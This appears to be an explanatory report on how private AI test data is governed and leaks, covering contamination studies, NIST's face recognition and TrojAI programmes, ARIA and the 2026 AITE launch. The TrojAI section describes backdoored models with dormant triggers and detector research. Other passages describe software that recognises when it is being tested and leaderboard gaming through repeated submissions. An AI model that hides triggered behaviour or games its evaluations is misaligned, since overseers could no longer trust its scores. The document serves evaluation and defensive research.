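# Access governance for non-public datasets in shared AI testing infrastructure

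## Why some AI test data is kept private, and how it leaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MATH, a widely used benchmark, contains 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Anyone can download MATH, including the answers. For some other tests, the tester holds the data and never gives it to the people whose models it tests. This data is called a sequestered test set. Tests like these can be part of a testbed, which consists of the shared computers, data, software and rules used to run many parties' AI systems under the same conditions.

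The term "restricted dataset" is broader than "secret test set". It means data that only approved people may use, or that people may use only for approved purposes. Hospital scans that universities study under contract are restricted, even if they aren't a secret test set. Access governance is the set of rules, contracts and technical barriers that determine who may see such data, where a model runs on it, and what anyone may publish afterwards.

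Governments have begun to build testbeds that use unreleased data. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, announced one that outside companies and researchers can join. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) gives two reasons for using such data: no model can have trained on it, and some owners do not want their data made public.

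### Reasons for restricting test data

One reason to keep test data private is to keep the test valid. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web, which can include test questions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data, and it can inflate the model's score. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, extend this concern from test questions to test methods. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected the official test from cues such as steering-wheel position and speed. They suspect this would have failed if the company had not known the test procedure in such detail.

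NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives three further reasons: data protection, intellectual property and national security. It announces a research agreement between NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's data. Data protection matters because a realistic test often needs records about real people. Intellectual property matters because a dataset may have been expensive for its owner to assemble. On national security, Bucknall and colleagues point out that a test of, for example, a model's hacking ability may itself contain harmful information, so a leak would do more damage than just making the scores unreliable.

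How long test data must stay private depends on why it is private. Exam questions need protection only until the test retires, when the tester can publish them, and if they leak earlier the tester can replace them at some expense. Medical records need protection even after the test retires, because a leaked record can't be made private again.

### Who wants what

The data provider supplies the dataset and wants to learn how models perform on its problem without losing control of the data. The model provider submits the model and wants a credible score. According to NIST's *FAQs* on the new programme, data providers get careful measurements of top models without having to run an evaluation, and model providers see how their model compares with others on the same data. A model provider usually also wants to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who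 has them can run the model.

The host, which runs the testbed, needs both sides to trust it. Outside researchers want to read the questions, check the scoring and repeat the measurement. The public mostly wants to know whether the systems work and are safe, and relies on those researchers to find mistakes.

Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which a model owner and an evaluator each require some information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may want to examine the model's weights, which the owner wants to keep private. The owner does not need the test questions themselves, but it may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and watching the evaluator's queries to get that proof reveals the questions.

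### Where the model meets the data

A test can bring model and data together in three places.

Testers of commercial models most commonly send each question to the developer through an API, an interface between programs, and the model answers from the developer's own computers. This protects the model's weights, but the questions reach the developer in plain text (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to store no prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify it. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, keep a separate "semi-private" test for commercial APIs, and they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on that one. The tester also cannot easily confirm that the model behind the API is the one that customers will get.

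The tester can instead run the model on its own systems, so the questions never leave them. This is simple with open-weight models, which anyone may download. However, *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, notes that everyone must then rely on the dataset's owner to run the test correctly. With proprietary models, the provider carries the main risk, since a stolen copy of the weights works anywhere, and few providers accept this risk. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

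Alternatively, the model and the data can both go to a neutral host, which runs the test and reports the score. Neither party sees the other's asset, but the host can access both. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, can take over part of the host's role.

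Outside researchers gain little from any of this, because without access to the questions they have to take the score on trust, whichever place the parties choose.

### Routes of leakage

Leakage is any escape of information about the test data. In the most familiar case, someone posts the test items online, other sites copy them, and a developer's web crawl collects the copies. Items can also leak through prompt logs whenever a tester uses a developer's API. This can happen without any plan to cheat, if the logs are kept in a store from which another team later draws training data.

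Test data can also leak through human error. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, notes that even with logging switched off, every researcher who handles private test data has to follow the rules without error. Published scores also reveal information, because a developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best can gradually fit a test it has never read. A model with access to files or the web may also find the answers during the test, and CAISI warns that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

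Sequestration does less against all this than one might hope. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the remedy it defeats, and they conclude that a private test set closes one route in five, the direct copying of items. Answers found during the test are another of the five. The remaining three need no leak at all:

- The source material may be public. A private genetics test built from published case reports is contaminated on the day its authors finish it, because the reports are already in the training data.
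- Time may have turned a prediction into a fact. A question about which gene causes a disease tests only recall if the model's training data includes the later discovery.
- The pattern may be familiar. A new puzzle can follow a template so common in training that the model never needs the reasoning the puzzle should test.

So a host has to ask where a dataset came from as well as who has seen it.

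### Canary strings

Makers of tests that do circulate usually protect them with a canary string, a unique run of characters placed in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and discard those files before training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks incorporated its string into their own. The string can also signal a possible leak, because a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on something that contained it.

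Filtering is voluntary, however. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, notes that canaries depend on developers knowing about them and acting on them, and do not stop a developer who wants an inflated score. They also do not help when someone pastes a test question into a forum without the string. A model that reproduces a canary may not have seen any test items, because articles about AI testing also quote canaries.

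Canary strings have a poor record so far. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that Google removes text matching known benchmark questions instead of filtering on canaries. The post considers matching the weaker method, but a Google employee replied that it is stronger, though they would personally have used both. The two seem to be talking about different material. Matching catches a copied question that has lost its canary, while canary filtering catches a marked discussion that never quotes the question.

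### How much contamination matters

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tested whether 31 open models predicted the original wording of two mathematics benchmarks better than a paraphrase. About half showed signs of leakage, mostly from the benchmarks' training portions. These are practice problems released for learning, and developers can legitimately use them if they say so. The study found only scattered hints that the actual test problems had leaked. Outsiders could rarely settle the matter from developers' disclosures. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) judged that developers had published enough information for 9 of the 30 models it examined.

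By 2026 developers were finding contamination in their own models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of this contamination and because many of the tasks had faulty grading. It urged others to put test data behind passwords and to filter strictly on canaries.

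To measure how large the effect is, researchers have to contaminate models on purpose, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. Every copy replaced ordinary web text, so models of a given size always trained on the same amount of text.

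With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. With around 100, they jumped to the maximum. Scores fell back to roughly zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, which showed that the models had learned the text but no mathematics.

Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, as measured by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the reference solutions. This was true even though the larger models also had more training text, so the copies were a smaller share of it. By the paper's figures, 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and about 2% of the largest model's.

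Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted a curve to the losses:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the amount of computing used in training, R is the number of copies of the test in the training data, and C₀ and α set how fast the loss falls as computing increases. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing. E was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained on at least one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve holds, training on one leaked copy lowers the loss further than unlimited training without the test would. That is far from certain, because the curve is based on only five small model sizes. One copy also had no visible effect on the scores.

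Other results suggest a weaker effect. Extra training on fresh text diluted the contamination, and the larger models lost their advantage sooner. Sampling answers with more randomness cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that leading models are far larger and can do real mathematics, so their thresholds may differ.

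Rewording also may not defeat contamination in bigger models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They found exact duplicates for half the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and duplicates in meaning for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Filters that look for shared runs of words miss duplicates in meaning. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on duplicates of benchmark problems, scores on some benchmarks rose by about 20%, and reworded duplicates helped as much as exact ones. Scores on unseen problems from the same benchmark rose by a similar amount.

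Keeping a test private can also hide its faulty questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and software engineers then reviewed those 286. The engineers judged each one from its instructions, grading tests and reference solution, which outsiders cannot see in a private set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks in the benchmark were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

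One compromise is to publish half of a benchmark, as the FACTS Grounding leaderboard does. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* describes a second benefit of this split: a model that scores much better on the public half has probably trained on it. The result from Spiesberger and colleagues makes that check look less reliable. If training on some items of a benchmark raises scores on the rest, training on the public half can also inflate scores on the private half, and the gap between them may be small.

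## NIST's earlier tests: face recognition, hidden Trojans and ARIA

A host can keep a whole test private if developers send their software to the data. NIST did this for years before it announced its AI Technology Evaluation in 2026. In its face recognition evaluations and in TrojAI, a programme on sabotaged AI models, the test data stayed on government computers and developers sent their software there. In a later pilot, ARIA, NIST left the chatbots on their developers' servers and relied on a signed agreement.

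### Face recognition

Face recognition software compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. NIST has published results from its current series of tests, originally called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), since June 2017. It has since split the programme into one branch for software that checks identity and another for software that analyses images, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). New developers were still joining the series in 2026, as Biometric Update reported in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

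To enter NIST's face recognition test, a developer signs the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). Nobody can enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results with the organisation's name. NIST also rejects applications from generic email addresses, which makes it harder for one developer to enter under several names.

The developer then fits its software to an interface, a fixed list of functions that NIST's own program can call. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) describes the main functions. One loads the software's settings. Another takes one or more photographs of a person and returns a template, which is a record of the face in a format the developer chooses. A third compares two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST knows which photographs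 show the same person, so it can calculate error rates from the scores without knowing how the software works. The errors are false matches, where the software accepts two different people as one, and false non-matches, where it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs.

Developers compile the software into a library, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, and encrypt it before sending it. For a recent video test, described in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST asks them to run the software through a validation package before providing a download link.

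*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists five steps in NIST's own work: validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication. Validation only confirms that the software gives the same outputs at NIST as it did at the developer's site. The validation images need not resemble the test images, so they reveal little about the test. Timing removes software that is too slow. The 2023 rules allowed no more than 1.5 seconds on one processor core for the typical photograph.

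Developers never receive the test photographs or any training images from NIST, and their software may not adapt to the photographs it processes. NIST set these rules to make the tests realistic, because customers nearly always use such products as shipped. The software also may not contact a server or open any other outside resource unless the interface allows it. If NIST detects an attempt, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports, and it may make the violation public.

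A developer may submit new software only once every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues say this limit is meant to slow down developers who would tune their software to the test data, and to save computing. NIST applies the same interval to its test of iris recognition. The main results pages cover only a developer's two latest algorithms, even if an older one was better.

#### Whose photographs, and what NIST publishes

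Much of the test data comes from other government agencies. The April 2019 edition of *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used visa photographs, police mugshots, "wild" images taken in uncontrolled conditions, and images from child exploitation cases. NIST (2021) used mugshots of 12 million people to test searches through large collections.

With data like this, NIST can answer questions that it could not answer with a public dataset. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) simulated passengers boarding aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplied the images, including 132,931 photographs of travellers leaving the United States. The team built 567 simulated flights of 420 passengers each and compared the departure photographs with photographs from earlier arrivals. With several earlier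 photographs per person, the best algorithm recognised every passenger on 545 of the flights. The team warned that it could not be sure how well its images represented those in the real boarding system.

NIST publishes each algorithm's speed and memory use, along with its error rates for whole datasets, groups of people and types of image. It updates the report whenever a new algorithm finishes testing. Outside researchers therefore learn a lot about the software, but they cannot inspect the photographs or check the labels that record who is in them.

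Some of those labels were wrong for the first two years. In 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots it had used since February 2017 with a set whose identity labels were much more reliable, and false non-match rates came out substantially lower. Some of the errors in the earlier reports had therefore come from the labels, not the software. NIST found and disclosed the problem, but outsiders would have struggled to find it because the published error rates didn't separate labeling errors from software errors.

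Outsiders also depend on NIST to choose the questions. In 2019, it examined whether accuracy differs by race, age and sex. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, some algorithms produced high rates of false positives for particular groups, but the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. NIST could publish this result without releasing any of the photographs.

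### The consent objection

In 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected in *Slate* to the way NIST obtained its photographs. They argued that the US government, companies and other researchers had tested face recognition on immigrants, abused children and dead people without consent. They described NIST as perhaps the worst offender in the opening of their article, which beSpacific reproduces in *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*.

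Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports on three researchers who used public documents and freedom of information requests to study NIST's test data. They found that it included images of US visa applicants, people under arrest and exploited children. They also criticised the Multiple Encounter Dataset, a collection of FBI mugshots that includes people who had not yet stood trial or have since died. Black people appear in 47.5% of its photographs but make up 12.6% of the US population. The researchers wanted ethicists and advocates for the affected groups, rather than NIST, to write the rules for face recognition.

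NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions, and that it had used the data in line with human subject protection review and applicable regulations. It added that the child exploitation images had stayed at DHS and were never transferred to NIST.

This reply deals more with custody and legality than with consent. NIST's Research Protections Office ruled that the boarding study was not human subjects research as federal regulations define it, so the consent rules for such research did not apply. A project can therefore pass review without anyone asking the travellers in the photographs for consent. That ruling covered only one study, and the office may have treated others differently.

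NIST's case is strongest for the child exploitation images. *CHEXIA-FACE 2016 Concept and API* describes an evaluation that used only these images, and DHS wanted to know whether face recognition could help its investigations. Developers cannot legally hold such images in most countries, so they could hardly test this themselves. Investigators also may not know who a child is, in which case they cannot ask for consent. These reasons do not apply to visa applicants, whom the government could have asked for consent when they applied.

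Keeping photographs sealed protects the people in them from further copying, but it does not substitute for their consent to take part. People in the Multiple Encounter Dataset lack even that protection, because NIST released the dataset, and the FAQ directs developers to it for sample mugshots.

### TrojAI: searching for hidden behaviour in sealed models

A Trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour planted in a model by an attacker that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. For example, a program that detects network intrusions might work normally until it meets traffic with a certain pattern, which it then lets through. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to develop detectors for such models. Work began in 2020, and NIST ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese,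 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final account.

The test items in TrojAI were models. A research team submitted a detector, which examined each model and estimated the probability that it contained a Trojan. The testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. The largest had 9 billion parameters. Since the testers had made the models themselves, they had no data provider to satisfy, and secrecy served mainly to keep the test valid.

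For most rounds, the organizers divided the models into a public training set, a sealed test set and a sealed holdout set for extra checks. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models and 100 models in each sealed set. Later rounds released far fewer training models, because a real buyer would rarely have hundreds of examples to learn from. One round in October 2024 gave teams only two training models and tested the teams on 21.

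NIST could have sent the test models to the teams and asked for answers. Reese and colleagues rejected this because researchers might then have found the Trojans by hand, when the aim was an automatic detector. Instead, a submission went through these steps:

1. The team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive.
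2. NIST's system looked for new files about every ten minutes. It accepted no incoming connections, so it had to fetch each submission itself.
3. The system copied the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and cut the connection to the internet.
4. The detector examined the sealed models. The system then saved the results and released the virtual machine.
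5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard and sent any relevant logs and plots to that team alone.

NIST did not vet the code in the containers, so it relied on this isolation. It also required each team to name a contact at its institution whom NIST could call if anything unusual happened. A separate practice server ran submissions on a few of the public models, so teams could find crashes without using the sealed models.

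#### What the feedback gave away

TrojAI teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, which in principle allowed about 240 submissions in the four months that a face recognition developer has to wait. Reese and colleagues recognised that such frequent scoring let a team fit its detector to the hidden set by trial and error. Logs could also leak information, since code that can read the sealed models may be able to write information about them to a log.

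NIST used the holdout set to check whether teams had been fitting their detectors to the test set. If they had, the detectors would have done much better on the test set than on the holdout models, for which the teams saw no scores. NIST made the comparison for an image classification round from February 2021, with 288 models in each sealed set. Detectors often did better on the public training models than on the sealed ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. This is encouraging, but it comes from one round, and the final report plots the results of only a few teams.

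Detectors did become specialised in another way. NIST took detectors from three image classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although at least one team's detectors became more general over time. A sealed test stops a team from memorising the items, but it can still build a detector that works well only on that kind of item.

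Teams also adapted to the scoring rule. At first the main score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so teams kept their stated probabilities away from 0 and 1. This improved their scores without making the detectors better at finding Trojans. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojan model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one.

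#### What the testers gained by keeping everything

NIST held both the detectors and the models, so the testers could run new experiments after a round without the teams' help. In one, they used models they had left out of the original tests because the triggers failed too often. Such weak Trojans might still help an attacker who can try many times.

The testers re-ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 for models that answer questions about a text, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. For a round with large language models, they re-ran each team's best detector. Four of these had scored perfectly on the original test, but results on the weaker Trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Both test sets had only 12 models, so neither result is precise. Even so, the public leaderboard alone would have made these detectors look much more reliable than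 they were.

In their closing lessons, Reese and colleagues call the sequestered set-up crucial for blind testing, including tests on kinds of trigger and model that the teams had never seen. They also describe its drawbacks. Researchers often write code expecting to be there to fix it, but here it had to run unattended on a machine they could not reach. A team whose container failed to start had to upload a new one, wait for NIST's system to find it, and wait again for the logs. Making good test models also became harder as models grew.

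Outsiders got more from TrojAI than from the face recognition tests because they could download the training models and NIST's testing software. But Reese and colleagues say they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did.

### ARIA: the chatbot stays with its developer

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot. All the applications had to be chatbots based on large language models.

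*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three tasks for chatbots: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and giving accurate travel information. For each task, NIST planned scripted tests of basic abilities, red teaming (people try to make the chatbot break its rules) and field testing (people use it normally).

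The television task avoided restricted data by using plot spoilers instead of real personal records to test whether a chatbot can protect private or dangerous information. A leaked spoiler does little harm, so the test needs little protection. But a chatbot that withholds spoilers may not be equally careful with medical records, and NIST would have to show that success at one predicts success at the other.

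#### The data transfer agreement

Each provider signed NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* before testing. It kept its application and gave NIST connecting software and login credentials, which NIST or a contractor used to build a website where testers could talk to the chatbot. The prompts therefore reached the provider, as in any test through a developer's API.

The agreement treats the connecting software and credentials as proprietary. NIST may use them only for the research project and must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, although it may keep one secure copy to prove that it followed the law and its own policies. The chatbot's answers are not proprietary, and NIST may publish them in anonymised form, together with the testers' prompts, the assessors' judgements and its own analysis. It may also share them with other developers in the project.

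The provider may also record the conversations. When the project ends, it may release its own chatbot's answers, but it must not release the rest of the logs, including the testers' prompts.

NIST's contractors remove personal information about testers and assessors from the conversations before passing them on. This does not remove it from the provider's copy. If a tester types a name or an address into the chatbot, the provider can record it before any contractor sees it.

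The agreement also allows the chatbot to adapt to a user within a session, but it must not carry anything over to the next one, and NIST must be able to reset it to the same starting state throughout the programme. This keeps the tested version constant. The provider must use its logs in accordance with the agreement's terms, but those terms restrict only release, and no clause expressly forbids training a later model on the prompts.

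NIST would also find it hard to discover a breach, because the agreement bars it from the provider's computer systems beyond the access needed for the test. The agreement includes no specific penalty for a provider that releases the prompts, so NIST would have to end the agreement or go to court. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and it expires on 1 February 2027. It does not specify whether the provider must keep the prompts private after that date.

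These gaps mattered little in the pilot because NIST intended to publish the conversations anyway. They would be serious for a secret test set, because a provider could copy it from its own logs on the first day of testing.

### Protection by contract and by physical custody

Physical custody means that one party keeps the data on machines it controls, so nobody else has a copy to misuse. A developer who wants the test questions would have to defeat a technical barrier. A contract lets the other party receive the data and limits what it may do with them. If a developer has received the questions under a contract, the host has to notice any misuse and prove it before a penalty can follow.

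Face recognition developers gave NIST working copies of their products. NIST agreed to take at least reasonable care of the software, to use it only for the agreed test and related corrections, and not to pass it to third parties without permission. In ARIA, the developers kept their models, and NIST had only their promise about the prompts. In both cases, where the software ran determined which side kept custody of its material and which had to rely on a contract.

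The older programmes also needed written rules to support custody. NIST can block a program's internet connection, but it relies on the participation agreement when it publishes an unflattering result under the developer's name. The rules also ban contacting servers and set a penalty for it, in case the block fails.

Custody is clearly the safer choice for a secret test set, but NIST's experience with it comes from testing fairly small programs. By 2019 the face recognition test no longer accepted software that needed a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Each TrojAI virtual machine had one such chip, with 32 gigabytes of memory and later 40. A leading language model can need many of these chips at once, and few developers let outsiders hold the weights. A host that wants to test such a model on secret data has to persuade the developer to hand it over, accept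 a contract like ARIA's, or find a technical method that protects both the weights and the data.

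## NIST's AI Technology Evaluation of 2026

NIST's sealed tests of face recognition software and Trojan detectors involved fairly small programs. NIST wants to test much larger models in a similar way with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) announced the programme on 27 July with three tests for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. NIST holds the test data and publishes the scores.

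A NIST (2026) presentation shows that the Information Technology Laboratory, which manages AITE, is separate from CAISI. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as the latest step in the Trump administration's policy of voluntary testing. In May, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, had announced a renegotiated deal that lets CAISI evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AITE's first three tests measure whether a model can do useful visual work, and none measures dangerous abilities, although Defense One says AITE focuses on safety.

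Later documents may use a different name for the programme. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is working the term "super intelligence" into its communications, according to NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division*.

### How the programme works

NIST wants to use private data, act as a neutral host, and measure how well the best models perform in many fields. Organisations can join as data providers or model providers. A data provider's dataset must be original, be inaccessible to others, and come with a meaningful task. NIST tests each submitted model on a growing number of datasets.

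According to the road map NIST published on 24 July, it will choose data providers in the early phases by how easy their tests look to add and how much impact it expects from them. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows. The published criteria for data do not cover how a provider obtained its records or whether the people in them consented. The main complaint about NIST's face recognition data concerned these issues. Favouring tests that are easy to add may also lead NIST to choose tidy image sets with short answers over hospital or police records, whose owners need a sealed host more.

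The road map has four phases and no dates, because the pace depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of further tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders.
2. It accepts a small number, and tries more kinds of task and more ways of scoring them.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scale.
4. It keeps growing and adapts to new needs.

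At full size, NIST wants AITE to run hundreds of tests automatically.

Anyone who can follow the evaluation plan and sign the Participation Agreement may take part. According to its programme page, NIST scheduled the plan's release for July and the first evaluations for August. The public documents are the road map, an overview, an FAQ page and a two- or three-page specification for each test. The Participation Agreement is not public, although it probably contains most of the rules a data provider would want to read before joining.

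The rules for NIST's GenAI challenges, a related programme, give some idea of what such an agreement covers, though they do not apply to AITE. NIST gives participants the full agreement when they register, but it also posts a summary. Participants may use NIST's data only for the challenge, and must not share it or quote their ranking in advertisements.

#### The leaderboard

In the road map, NIST promises to publish results for each "eligible" model, with the model's name, the dataset, the task, the score and a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the results will cover all submitted systems and the organisations behind them, and that summary reports will be updated at least once a year. NIST does not define "eligible". If a developer can prevent a poor result from being published, the published scores will make models look better than they are.

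On 14 August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry, "Example Model 1", with a submission date of 1 May. The overview describes it only as an open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST promises in its road map to name models, but it has not named this one, so nobody outside NIST can download it and study its mistakes. Results from one unnamed model, already most of a year old at the launch, also reveal little about what the leading models can do.

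### The first three tests

Lower scores are better in all three tests, but each test has its own scale, so scores cannot be compared across tests.

| Test | Trials | Input | Answer | Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | One image | Probabilities of no dot, a single dot or a double dot | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | One image and a list of variants | Whether the whole list is correct | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
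| Public safety events | 3,000 | Three video frames | Whether they show an event | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

NIST calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples of trials from the results, allowing repeats within a sample, and recalculates the score for each sample to see how much it varies.

All three datasets date from April 2026, after the example model's release, so the model cannot have trained on the finished test items. It may still have trained on their source material. For example, NIST does not say whether the DNA data underlying the genome test was already public.

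#### Genome variants

To find where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome, a laboratory reads the DNA in many fragments. Software then lines up the fragments against the reference and lists the differences, or variants. The software makes mistakes, particularly in some regions of the genome. In this test, the model is given an image of the sequencing data for a small region and a list of variants that are supposedly there, and it must decide whether the whole list is correct. According to NIST's specification (2026), the labels come from a highly accurate assembly of the genome, which experts confirmed, and the test concentrates on difficult regions.

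A miss occurs when the model accepts a list that contains an error. A false alarm occurs when it rejects a correct list. The score is the average of the two rates:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

Suppose a model ignores the image and rejects a share q of all lists at random. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct lists it rejects, is q. Its miss rate, the share of faulty lists it accepts, is 1 − q. The average of the two rates is (1 − q + q) / 2, which is 0.5 for any q. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on average, and accepting or rejecting every list scores exactly 0.5. The mix of faulty and correct lists in the test does not affect these scores, because the false-alarm rate covers only correct lists and the miss rate covers only faulty ones.

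The example model's score of 0.5606 is worse than chance, and bad luck is an implausible explanation because the whole interval lies above 0.5. Reversing all of the model's answers would change each error rate to one minus itself and improve the score to 0.4394. The model may therefore be detecting real information in the images but mapping it to the wrong answers.

The specification doesn't cover refusals or garbled answers. Another possibility is that NIST counts these as errors, in which case a model that gave unusable answers in 12% of trials and guessed in the rest would have an error rate of 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56.

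NIST publishes only the average of the two error rates, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. A model that accepts 60% of faulty lists and rejects 52% of correct ones scores 0.56, the same as a model that accepts 90% of faulty lists and rejects 22% of correct ones. NIST could publish both rates without revealing any test images.

Newer models also do poorly on scientific images. On *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life science images, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, answering 26.5% of questions correctly. The questions and scoring differ from NIST's, so this result is weak evidence of how the same models would do on the genome test.

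#### Quantum dots

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons, and it may be useful for building quantum computers. To tune one, physicists vary the voltages on its electrodes and plot the electrical response in a charge stability diagram. The model takes a patch of such a diagram and gives the probabilities of no dot, a single dot and a double dot.

The correct answers are also probabilities. According to NIST's specification (2026), an algorithm reduced each diagram to a line drawing and calculated the probability of each state from its geometry. Four experts then independently checked the labelled diagrams by eye.

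For each image, NIST squares the difference between the model's probability and the correct one for each of the three states, then averages the three squares. The final score is the average over all 641 images.

A model that knows nothing can answer one third for every state. If the correct answer is a single dot with certainty, its error is:

((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 0.222

If the correct answer is less certain, the error is smaller. So a model can always score 0.222 or better without looking at the images, and the example model did worse than that. Without the division by three, the same uninformed answer would score up to 0.667, and 0.27 would look like a good result.

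Even so, the model may have learned something from the images. When the labels are close to certain, a model that puts all its confidence in one state scores about 0 if it is right and 0.667 if it is wrong. Picking states at random with full confidence would average about 0.444. A fully confident model that was right 60% of the time would score about 0.27, so the example model may be overconfident. But a model that always picked the same state with full confidence would also score about 0.27 if 60% of the patches showed that state, and NIST does not publish the proportions.

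Other models have done fairly well on related material. *QCalEval* (2026) tests vision-language models on 243 samples of the plots that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers. The plots come from superconducting qubits and neutral atoms, not quantum dots. The best general-purpose model averaged a score of 72.3 without worked examples.

#### Public safety events

In the third test, the model receives three frames from a video and classifies whether they show a public safety event. The videos are scripted and mostly filmed at a distance, and human annotators labelled them. Using scripted scenes lets NIST avoid footage of real victims, but a model that recognises staged emergencies may do worse on real ones.

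The specification by NIST (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases. NIST divides the total cost by that of the best fixed answer, which is never to raise an alarm. The result is:

C = P_miss + 1,980 × P_false alarm

The 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 / 0.01. A model that always answers "no" misses every event and scores 1.

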